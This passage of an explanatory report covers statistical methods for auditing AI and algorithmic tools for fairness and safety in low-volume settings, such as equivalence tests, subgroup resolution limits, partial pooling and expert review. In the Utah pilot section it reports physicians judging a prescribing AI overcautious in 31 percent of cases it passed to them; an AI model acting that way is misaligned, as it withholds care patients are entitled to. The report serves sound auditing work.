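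Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object that the four-fifths rule was never a legal definition of discrimination. The agencies meant it to guide their enforcement priorities, and courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. It is also a poor statistical test because it ignores sample size. They compare two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men. Even the larger firm's figures are not conclusive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if it treated both sexes alike.

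Suppose the referral tool's true referral rate is 50 percent for both groups. In a year with 180 group A patients and 20 group B patients, there is a 19 percent chance that group B's observed rate falls below four-fifths of group A's, and a 15 percent chance of the reverse. Among the 30 hospitals, about six would find apparent discrimination against group B each year, and four or five would find it against group A. The chance of apparent discrimination against group B falls to 5 percent only after about 73 group B patients, which would take one hospital nearly four years.

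If the true selection rates for two groups are 50 and 40 percent, their ratio is exactly four-fifths, so the tool just passes. The observed ratio will still fall below that threshold about half the time, no matter how many decisions are recorded. More data can show which side of the threshold a tool is on only if its true ratio is some distance from it.

Significance tests avoid most of these false alarms but miss large gaps. Suppose a hospital's tool refers 90 of 180 patients in group A and six of 20 in group B. The rates are 50 and 30 percent, and their ratio of 0.6 is far below four-fifths. But a gap at least this large would arise about 9 percent of the time between groups with equal rates, so it isn't significant by the usual standard. In very large samples, Raghavan and Kim note, even trivial differences become significant. With 100,000 people in each group and rates near 50 percent,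 a gap of half a percentage point is significant. The two researchers report that courts consider both the size of a gap and its significance, and they think this approach would suit algorithms too.

The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.75 fails, although the rates are only half a percentage point apart. Another employer hires 90 and 73 percent and passes, despite a gap of 17 points. Counting rejections instead of hires would reverse both verdicts, because the first employer rejects 98 and 98.5 percent, while the second rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones. With a medical tool, the harm comes from being turned down, so an auditor who reports only the ratio of referrals could miss a large difference in refusals.

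Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the rule as a target. Some firms remove data from a model and rebuild it until it passes, which may reduce their legal risk without making the model fairer. A firm can also add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data. Even without such tactics, a result applies only to the population in the data, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. But Raghavan and Kim do not want to abandon comparisons of selection rates, because selection rates, unlike error rates, don't depend on "right answers" drawn from past decisions, which will be biased if those decisions were.

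### Finding no difference is not showing equal treatment

At the hospital that referred 30 percent of group B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 percentage point in group B's favour to 41 points against it. This interval is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the record. The hospital might therefore report "no statistically significant disparity", even though its record is compatible with a very large disparity as well as with equal treatment.

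To show that groups are treated alike, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, such as 5 points, rather than zero, and the auditor has to find evidence against it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) adapts this method from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two versions of a drug act alike.

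1. Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes the tolerance.
2. The auditor estimates the gap and calculates its 90 percent confidence interval. This corresponds to two tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction.
3. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the tool passes. If the whole interval lies outside, it fails.
4. In any other case, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

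The 90 percent interval for the hospital's 20-point gap runs from 2 to 38 points. It includes gaps both smaller and larger than the 5-point tolerance, so the verdict is insufficient information. The verdict would be the same if the tool had referred exactly half of each group, because the interval would then extend 19 points in either direction. With an interval that wide, no record with referral rates near 50 percent could pass after one year.

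If both true rates are 50 percent, a test needs about 1,700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points. With the hospital's nine-to-one mix, about 950 people from group B would be enough, but reaching that number would take 48 years. If the true gap is 2 points instead of zero, equal-sized groups need about 3,400 people each, twice as many, because the gap is closer to the tolerance. The equivalence version of the four-fifths rule is a looser standard, which requires showing that the ratio of selection rates lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If the true rates are equal, that takes about 190 group B patients, or nearly ten years.

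The choice of tolerance can determine whether a system passes, even when data are plentiful. Huang and Hooker tested the car insurance quotes that 34 Illinois companies gave for one standard driver across 923 zip codes. One company, Garrison, charged about 9 percent more in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in white zip codes of comparable risk. The 90 percent interval was narrow, from roughly 8 to 11 percent. This range is within the four-fifths band, but Huang and Hooker also required the gap to be below 5 percent of the average premium, and all 34 companies failed that test.

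### Who has to prove what

The choice between the two tests also determines who bears the burden of proof. A test of difference starts from the assumption that the tool is fair, so the people affected, or an auditor acting for them, have to prove otherwise. With an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the tool is unfair, and the deployer or provider has to show that any gap is tolerable. Singh and colleagues suggest the test of difference for external audits, which look for unfairness, and say a company checking its own model might prefer the equivalence test.

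These presumptions affect how much data organisations disclose. Cen and Alur point out that if an auditor has to prove unfairness, the audited organisation gains by releasing as little data as possible. Raghavan and Kim also warn that firms may choose small datasets because these are less likely to produce significant results. If the organisation has to prove fairness instead, it has a reason to supply more data. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's rules for automated hiring tools require "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, a fair tool can never satisfy the requirement, because a significance test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

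Huang and Hooker argue that the burden of proof should fall on the firm, which controls the system. This is reasonable for an insurer that can produce thousands of quotes on demand. But a hospital can't produce more patients, and if it had to prove equal treatment to within 5 points from its own record, it could never use even a fair tool. Patients in both groups would then lose whatever benefit the tool offers. Presuming that the tool is fair, however, would leave group B unprotected against a 10-point gap for a decade. It is more honest to return Huang and Hooker's third verdict than to make either presumption, provided that the verdict leads to further action. They recommend collecting more data or following an escalation procedure agreed in advance.

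*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the presumption that a model is fair the optimist's and the presumption that it is unfair the pessimist's. It illustrates the optimist's with a model that should be at least 70 percent accurate for every group. For a group of 1,000, a measured accuracy below 67 percent is enough to overturn the optimist's presumption. For a group of 20, the same calculation overturns it only if the model gets ten or fewer decisions right, while a pessimist would need at least 17 right before accepting that the model is fair. A result from 11 to 16 overturns neither presumption, so the verdict depends on which one the regulator chose beforehand.

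## Can an audit find harm to a rare subgroup?

Group B in the invented example makes up 10 percent of patients, but a tool can harm much smaller groups. It might work well for women overall and for older people overall, but still fail older women. Auditors use the term "subgroup" for any set of people who share one or more attributes.

An auditor can find harm to a subgroup only if its members appear in the decisions being audited. If a subgroup makes up 1 percent of patients, one hospital should expect two members among its 200 decisions a year. By the same arithmetic as for clean records, the hospital will see none in about 13 percent of years, and it needs a year and a half for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

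### The resolution limit

Suppose the tool turns down half of all patients but every member of the subgroup. If it treated the subgroup like everyone else, the probability of it turning down all k members by chance would be 0.5^k, which is 6.25 percent for four members and about 3 percent for five. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which looks only for harm, therefore can't detect anything until the hospital has seen five members, which takes two and a half years on average.

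If the tool turns down a share r of all patients, this test can detect harm only in subgroups of at least k patients, where k is the smallest whole number for which r^k is at most 0.05.

| Share of all patients turned down | Members needed, if the tool turns down all of them | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | 1 year |
| 50 percent | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 80 percent | 14 | 7 years |
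| 90 percent | 29 | 14.5 years |

These minimums are for the most extreme harm. If the tool turned down 80 percent of the subgroup and 50 percent of everyone else, the test would need about 16 members, or eight years of cases, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this boundary a resolution limit. In a subgroup of ten, at least six members must be turned down to count as evidence of harm if the overall refusal rate is 30 percent, eight if it is 40 percent, and nine if it is 50 percent. Below a certain size, a subgroup is in the "no-power" zone, where even the most extreme disparity is not statistically significant. At an overall refusal rate of 90 percent, they put the edge of this zone at 35 members instead of 29, because their test also looks for favourable treatment and so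 allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on the unfavourable side.

The limit is lower for outcomes that are rare overall. If the tool misses 5 percent of patients who need surgery, it would miss two out of two such patients from the subgroup by chance only once in 400 times. But if one in five members of the subgroup needs surgery, a hospital sees one such patient every two and a half years, so even this test takes five years.

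Ferrara and colleagues use the standard formulas for confidence intervals only if at least 30 people fall into each of four categories: turned down or accepted, inside or outside the subgroup. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method:

1. The auditor starts with a uniform prior over all possible divisions of people among the four categories.
2. The auditor updates this prior with the actual counts.
3. A computer draws many plausible divisions from the result and calculates the gap between the subgroup and everyone else in each.
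4. The auditor takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these gaps, and reports a disparity only if the range excludes zero.

When the tool has rejected all five members of a subgroup, the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary accepted member and one imaginary rejected member, so the estimated rejection rate is 6/7, or 86 percent, with a range from 54 to almost 100 percent. If the subgroup had only four members, all rejected, the range would start at 48 percent, which is compatible with an overall rejection rate of 50 percent. The method gives a sensible range for a group of any size, but it doesn't change the resolution limit.

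Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. They randomly split a dataset on criminal defendants 20 times, then trained and audited a model on each split. For one small subgroup, the 10-point rule flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same verdict every time. In a large subgroup from US census data, their test found a significant gap that the 10-point rule missed.

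### More attributes, more subgroups

Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2^10, or 1,024, subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Himmelreich and colleagues, gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which makes 2,592 subgroups. If the invented tool's patients were spread evenly over these, all 30 hospitals together would see about two members of each subgroup a year.

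Real populations are spread unevenly across subgroups, which makes the smallest ones even smaller. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records for *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The sample included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by age, sex and ethnicity gave 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members.

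Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 100 independent tests on a fair tool, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about five will flag a subgroup by mistake. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the 100 subgroups becomes 0.05 percent. If the tool turns down half of all patients, the auditor now needs 11 patients instead of five to flag a subgroup that the tool always turns down, because 0.5^11 is the first power of 0.5 below 0.05 percent. One hospital would need five and a half years to see 11 such patients.

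The number of members the correction requires in each subgroup grows slowly with the number of subgroups. Testing 10,000 subgroups instead of 100 raises the requirement by only seven members, to 18. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) similarly concludes that the Bonferroni correction delays detection only modestly in systems that collect people's reports of harm and test continuously for groups that report too often. But the delay can be long in a low-volume deployment, where seven more members take three and a half years to arrive.

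A less strict alternative limits the share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability that luck would produce a disparity at least as large as the observed one, and sorts these from smallest to largest. With 100 subgroups, the limit is 0.05 percent for the smallest p-value, 0.10 percent for the next, 0.15 percent for the one after that, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags its subgroup and all those before it.

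This procedure helps most when harm is widespread. If the tool turned down every member of ten subgroups out of 100, the audit would need only eight members of each to detect the harm, because the tenth-smallest p-value has to be at most 0.5 percent. If the tool harmed only one subgroup, the audit would normally still need 11 members, because that subgroup's p-value would have to meet the same 0.05 percent threshold as under Bonferroni. The procedure's guarantee in this setting also assumes that no subgroup's share of the population is close to zero.

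### Searching for a subgroup that nobody has named

An auditor can test each subgroup on a list, but the harm may fall on a combination of traits that nobody thought to list. Software can search for such combinations, though some will always look bad by chance. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a model performs unusually well or badly, guards against this by searching one part of the data for suspicious subgroups and testing them on the other. This precaution is sound, but if a hospital sees two members of a subgroup a year, splitting a year's data evenly leaves one for the search and one for the test.

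The search can also be too hard for computers. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study a simple kind of subgroup, in which each attribute has a weight and the members are everyone whose weighted attributes add up to more than zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably find the most unfairly treated subgroup of this kind, or even one with a small fraction of its unfairness. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, detecting a hidden pattern in noisy equations, is as hard as experts believe. Earlier work by Kearns and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues established similar results for broader families of subgroups.

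This search is hard because of the number of attributes, not the rarity of the subgroup, since each subgroup in the proof contains half the population. In low-volume deployments, the number of patients is usually a tighter limit than computing power. Ten yes-or-no attributes give about 59,000 subgroups if each attribute can also be ignored, and an ordinary computer can check them all. But after a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, a subgroup that the tool always turns down would need 21 members to be detected, and one hospital would take more than ten years to see that many.

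Auditors who choose their own test cases also face a limit. In Ajarra and Basu (2026), *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor repeatedly submits one person from each group and learns how the model's decisions differ. Ajarra and Basu prove that even when the auditor uses all earlier answers to choose the next set of people, the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the patterns of unequal treatment that the auditor can't rule out beforehand. In the worst case, many of these patterns differ from one another on a single combination of people, and the auditor can only check such combinations one at a time. To use fewer queries, the auditor has to accept mistakes on a larger share of comparisons.

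Measuring the average gaps between groups named in advance is easier, and the amount of data required doesn't depend on this complexity. That amount rises in proportion to the number of groups and quadruples when the auditor halves the margin of error.

### Borrowing information from other subgroups

Auditors often leave out tiny subgroups or merge them into an "other" category. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) reports that the researchers had to merge groups in their earlier audit of a hospital's COVID-19 risk model, and that the merged category had little use. It combined Asian and American Indian patients, among others, which hid any differences between them.

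Partial pooling keeps the subgroups separate but draws each one's rate towards the overall average, more strongly the smaller the subgroup. The estimate is w times the subgroup's own rate plus (1 − w) times the average, where

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Weight given to the subgroup's own rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 |
| t | Standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups, or how far a typical subgroup is from the average | 0.1 |
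| s² | Variance of a single decision, which is 0.5 × 0.5 at an average rate of 50 percent | 0.25 |
| n | Number of members in the record | 5 |

In the example, the tool turned down all five members of a subgroup, and the average rejection rate is 50 percent. The subgroup's own rate of 100 percent gets a weight of one-sixth, so the estimate of its rejection rate falls to about 58 percent.

Such a large correction is reasonable if subgroups differ by only about 10 points. A rate based on five people is typically wrong by about 22 points, and partial pooling reduces that to about 9. But an auditor who ignored the five cases and assumed that every subgroup was average would typically be wrong by only 10 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that subgroups are similar, rather than from the five cases.

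Medical researchers use the same idea to estimate how well a drug works in different kinds of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance proposes it too, and evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials suggests that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones.

More elaborate methods also select which subgroups to borrow data from. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression estimates each subgroup's rate from its age group, sex and ethnicity, from clinical facts such as earlier hospital stays, and from a separate term for the exact combination. A penalty keeps the effect of each factor small unless the data support a larger one. As the penalty grows from zero, the estimates move from each subgroup's own rate towards a single average for all. Herlihy and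 colleagues choose the penalty that best predicts data held back from the calculation.

Herlihy and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 from nearly 74,000 admissions and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each subgroup's own rate, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Two older forms of pooling, one based on the formula above, did about as well. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. An auditor would need about 56 percent more patients to narrow an interval by 20 percent with data alone, which is roughly one extra patient a year for a subgroup with two members a year.

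In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) pool information about the scores that a model gives to patients. They simulated five million people and six kinds of model, then estimated performance from much smaller samples. In all six settings, at least one version of their method was more accurate than using each subgroup's own data alone, and the smallest subgroups gained most. However, when Herlihy and colleagues tried the method on the diabetes data, its intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The method also needs scores, so an auditor couldn't use it on a tool that gives only yes-or-no advice.

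Borrowing doesn't produce a useful estimate for every subgroup. Wastvedt and colleagues developed a new method to separate the ethnic groups they had merged in the COVID-19 audit. They wanted to estimate the share of patients in danger whom the model failed to flag. For Black patients, the new method gave a useful estimate from only 11 missed cases. About 55 of the 3,649 patients (1.5 percent) were American Indian or Alaska Native, and for them the interval ran from 0 to 100 percent. The 14 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients were still too few to separate, so the researchers grouped them with Asian patients.

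### How pooling can hide the harm

Partial pooling is accurate on average across subgroups, but an auditor is often looking for one that differs from the rest. Suppose the tool turns down every member of one subgroup. That subgroup's own rate is then correct, and the pooled estimate of 58 percent is 42 points too low. With t still at 0.1, the pooled estimate reaches 75 percent after 25 members and 90 percent after 100, and one hospital would take 50 years to see 100 members.

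The problem is worse if t is estimated from the data, as it usually is. Suppose there are 100 subgroups of equal size, and the tool turns down half the members of 99 and all the members of the last. The true rates hardly vary, so t is only about 0.05. After five members, the estimate for the harmed subgroup is only about 53 percent, because such a small t makes a rate far from the average implausible.

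This depends on what the auditor assumes about exceptions. The formula works best if true rates follow a bell-shaped curve around the average, where extreme cases almost never occur. An auditor could instead assume that one subgroup in 100 is always rejected and the rest are treated normally. The probability that this subgroup is the exception would then be about 24 percent after five rejections out of five, and about 95 percent after 11 out of 11. A 24 percent chance of total exclusion is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor who saw only an estimated rejection rate of 53 percent would seem to have no reason to do so.

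Miller and colleagues saw a similar failure in simulations where performance depended on combinations of attributes, as with the tool that serves women and older people well but fails older women. A version of their method that added up the effects of each attribute did much worse than using each subgroup's own data. They recommend checking whether the pooled model fits each subgroup and going back to the subgroup's own data if it doesn't, but a subgroup of five provides little data for such a check. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports the same weakness in estimates of school test results, where heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups they were pooled with.

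Pooling also shrinks the gaps between groups. In the five-member example, the gap between the subgroup and the average shrinks from 50 points to eight. An auditor who publishes pooled estimates should therefore publish the raw counts next to them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting raw disparities, confidence intervals, subgroup sizes and the smallest disparity the audit could have detected.

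### What a fairness measure for small groups should do

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing the measure of fairness. Kearns and colleagues, for example, multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population, so that noisy figures from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness audits are supposed to protect. If the largest acceptable weighted disparity is 0.01, a model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population, right about everyone else, and still pass. They argue that this violates a principle they call "minimal justice", that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others.

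They also want a measure to apply one idea of fairness consistently. A measure that demands equality but allows severe discrimination against a small number of people is inconsistent.

Their remaining requirement is that a measure should not reward bad behaviour, such as avoiding data collection. Suppose a model is 85 percent accurate overall and 15 percent accurate for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20 percent, and neither accuracy changes, the weighted disparity rises to 0.14, so the model looks 20 times as unfair even though it is no worse. Himmelreich and colleagues found this effect in real datasets too. In two of the four they examined closely, adding data on a small group made the measure worse for every small group they tried.

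One proposal is to ask whether a model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the model's accuracy in each group. A pessimistic auditor, who presumes the model is unfair, takes the lowest lower bound across the groups as the accuracy the model has demonstrated for everyone. This applies the same standard to groups of any size, and more data usually helps a good model. An optimistic auditor uses the upper bounds, so sparse data can make a model look better. In tests on 18 datasets, however, the optimistic figure generally rose with more data, because the models themselves improved.

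Under the proposal, a model that is 95 percent accurate for most people and 71 percent accurate for one subgroup passes a 70 percent standard, although many people would call that unfair. The proposal's simple formula for the interval is also unreliable for tiny groups. It gave a lower limit below zero for one subgroup with a single member, and if a model is right about all five members of a subgroup, it gives an accuracy of exactly 100 percent with no uncertainty. The exact method from the rule of three avoids this. With that method, five correct decisions out of five support an accuracy of at least 55 percent, and it takes 29 correct decisions in a row to support 90 percent.

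Most rare subgroups in a low-volume deployment will not reach that number for years. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a subgroup as unresolved and using a different kind of evidence if there is reason to suspect harm. This includes how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome, and what the organisation's documents show about its practice.

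## How can an auditor learn more from each case?

The calculations so far treat each decision as either a success or a failure. But an auditor with only 200 cases has time to study every one of them. At half an hour a file, a specialist could review one hospital's year in 100 hours, whereas nobody could read every file from an emergency service with 170,000 visits. Close study can show whether the decisions counted as clean really were, and it produces evidence that a tally of failures leaves out. It adds no cases, however, so it can't bring the upper bound after 200 clean decisions below 1.5 percent.

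### Reviewing every decision

Expert review gives a reference answer for each case within days, including cases where the tool turned the patient down and the hospital might never learn the outcome. That answer is useful only if the reviewer is more reliable than the tool and doesn't simply follow it.

The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, a tool that assesses photographs of skin lesions and recommends which patients can leave the urgent cancer pathway. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on its use at two English hospital trusts. A dermatologist working with the company reviewed all 3,344 cases that DERM had marked for discharge and overturned 1,317 of those decisions. Twelve of the overturned cases were skin cancer, all assessed by the first of two software versions. Without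 the review, these cancers would have been recorded only if the patients had come back.

The same figures show that DERM was not necessarily wrong when the reviewer disagreed with it. The reviewer overturned 39 percent of DERM's discharges, but of those overturned cases, fewer than 1 percent were cancers, and hospital dermatologists later discharged more than a third. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right either, because patients discharged by both DERM and the reviewer were not checked again unless the problem returned. In a *Response* to critics, the researchers partly accepted that missing cases might have biased their results, but denied that this substantially undermined them.

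Reviewers also disagree with each other. In a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, Doctronic's AI system handles renewals of existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician has to approve every renewal, and any disagreement gets a further review and a risk score, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases. The share of doubtful renewals is therefore 9 percent if one objection is enough and 3 percent if both physicians must object. The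 sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

An auditor checking for a failure rate of 1 percent needs reviewers who wrongly fault less than 1 percent of sound decisions. If they wrongly fault 3 percent, a year of about 200 decisions at one hospital will produce about six false failures and two real ones. A second reviewer and a rule for settling disagreements are probably worth the extra hours.

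The Utah pilot also shows that a count of safety incidents can miss overcautious decisions. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. But physicians later judged that the system had been overcautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them on clinical grounds. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that such caution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. An auditor should worry more about overcaution in the invented example, where the harm comes from withheld care. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second phase of the pilot will include checks on only 10 percent of cases, which at the invented hospital would mean 20 a year.

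A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may adopt its mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists with AI assistance missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancerous slides. The mistakes that the AI induced came from only six cases, and pathologists working without the AI found the cancer in four of them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 29 of the AI's 46 false alarms over large calcium deposits, but only nine of its 42 over benign masses. Reviewers should therefore record their own answer before they see the tool's.

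Review can also show that a tool was right when it was first marked wrong. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 scans on which an AI system reported fractures that radiologists had not mentioned. More detailed scans confirmed seven of the 11, so seven findings originally counted as errors were correct. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and the proportion may not hold for the rest.

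### Looking for causes

An auditor who knows why a failure happened can work out which other patients are at risk. The six pathology cases had features in common, such as artefacts, slanted cuts through the tissue, or an invasive cancer under a normal surface. The AI had also given all six a low confidence score. A hospital could immediately start sending slides with low scores to a second pathologist.

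At the two English trusts, a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert investigated the cancers that DERM had marked for discharge, including three rare cancers it had labelled benign. Two of the three were melanomas beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and the panel concluded that staff should not have submitted them to a tool that works from photographs of the skin's surface. A tally would have counted all three as misses by the software, but for two of them the remedy was better selection of patients. However, a panel that can declare cases unsuitable can also make a tool's record look better than it is, so the panel should be independent of the tool's maker.

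When an auditor investigates a case from outputs alone, the cause they find is only a hypothesis, but they can test it on later cases. Suppose the referral tool missed a patient whose scan report was in the file as a photograph instead of text, and the auditor suspects that the tool can't read photographs. Over the next year, 12 more patients arrive with photographed reports, and the tool fails three of them. If its failure rate for these patients were 1 percent, three or more failures would happen about one time in 5,000. Twelve patients are enough here because the auditor named the group before seeing the results.

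### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a grave failure but didn't, for instance because a doctor overrode the tool's advice. Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber failures. Suppose there is one grave failure for every ten near misses, and a hospital expects 20 near misses and two failures a year. An estimate of the failure rate based on the near misses would typically be off by about 20 percent, compared with about 70 percent for one based on the failures.

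This works only if near misses and grave failures share their causes. The 12 cancers that the reviewer caught in DERM's discharges meet this condition well, because the tool's mistake would have been the same if nobody had caught it. The condition is harder to meet when the near misses are a different kind of event from the grave failures. Suppose half of the invented hospital's grave failures come from files with missing pages, which never cause a near miss because the doctor doesn't see the pages either. If the provider fixes the cause of 90 percent of the near misses, near misses fall from 20 a year to two, but grave failures fall only from two to 1.1.

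The Utah pilot has a similar gap. Its reviewers rated the reported disagreements between the system and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which disagreements over ordinary renewals would be unlikely to expose.

### Grades instead of yes or no

Grading errors by severity keeps the minor ones from hiding the major ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* graded an AI system's errors on body scans and found 266 minor, 91 intermediate and 20 major. All 20 major errors were missed findings, eight of them in the liver. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, a system missed 38 cases of clouding in the lung but still marked 25 of those X-rays as abnormal, so a doctor would have had a reason to look at them.

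Grades can also reveal weaknesses when there are no failures to count. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients before they see a doctor. Physicians watched all 100 conversations live, with instructions to stop any that threatened harm, and never had to. By the rule of three, this suggests that such stops would be needed in at most about 3 percent of conversations. Evaluators also graded treatment plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them, and they rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

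Grading decisions can greatly reduce the number an auditor needs to review. Suppose reviewers grade each referral decision on a fine scale, the grades follow a bell curve, and the worst 1 percent count as failures. If the whole curve shifts down until 2 percent are failures, the average grade falls by about 0.27 standard deviations. Detecting this change with 80 percent power takes about 83 graded decisions, or five months at one hospital, compared with about 900 decisions, or four and a half years, if the auditor only counts failures. But this advantage depends on the whole curve shifting. If the extra failures all come from a few unusual patients, the average hardly changes, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the system has not become worse.

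### What richer outputs save

Many tools calculate a score and then turn it into a yes or no, so an auditor could ask for the score. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* measured how many queries this saves. The researchers used two US datasets to train models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then audited the models for a gap between men and women of more than 5 percentage points. The auditor received people one at a time, in random order, from a fixed pool. After each answer, a test compared the best explanation with a gap above 5 points to the best one with a smaller gap. The auditor declared a violation if the larger-gap explanation fitted 16 times as well as the other, and compliance if the smaller-gap explanation fitted about 4.75 times as well. Otherwise the audit continued until it had used 4,000 people or the whole pool.

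The researchers repeated each audit 20 times with three kinds of output: the decision alone, the probability behind it, and the raw score from which the model computes that probability. The table gives the average number of queries for the more thoroughly trained of two models.

| Dataset and what the auditor compared | True gap, in points | Decisions | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
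| Census survey, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Census survey, share of high earners recognised | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly inconclusive |
| Adult, share of high earners recognised | 7.5 | 2,751, mostly inconclusive | 2,757, mostly inconclusive | 2,512, mostly inconclusive |

Using raw scores reduced the number of queries needed to audit selection rates by 60 to 70 percent. Using probabilities halved the number on the Adult data, but on the census survey it reduced the number by only 8 percent for one model and by almost nothing for the other. When the true gap was 7.5 points, close to the limit of 5, no kind of output helped much. The hypothetical hospital would need three and a half years to make even 708 decisions.

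Using scores also changes what the auditor tests. The auditor compares average scores, and two groups can have different averages but equal shares above the threshold for a yes. A verdict on scores is therefore only indirect evidence about decisions.

Stopping early also made audits less likely to reach a verdict. With decisions alone, the early-stopping audit of selection rates on the census survey reached the right verdict in 75 percent of runs, while a fixed sample of 4,000 did so in every run. For the 7.5-point gap, early stopping was right in 20 percent of runs and the fixed sample in 100 percent. The remaining early-stopping runs were inconclusive rather than wrong, but their stopping thresholds carry no exact guarantee against false alarms.

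### Checking after every case

A hospital that reviews each decision will want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its 5 percent false-alarm rate holds only for a single look at the data and rises with each extra look.

Suppose the auditor at the hypothetical hospital tests after every case whether the failure rate exceeds 1 percent. The test raises an alarm after one failure in the first five cases, two in the first 35, three in the first 82, and so on. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the chance of a false alarm during the first year is about 14 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* notes that an auditor who keeps testing this way is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

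A sequential likelihood-ratio test avoids this by updating a score after each case. The score measures how much better a bad failure rate fits the record than an acceptable one. For example, the acceptable rate might be 1 percent and the bad rate 10 percent.

1. The score starts at 1.
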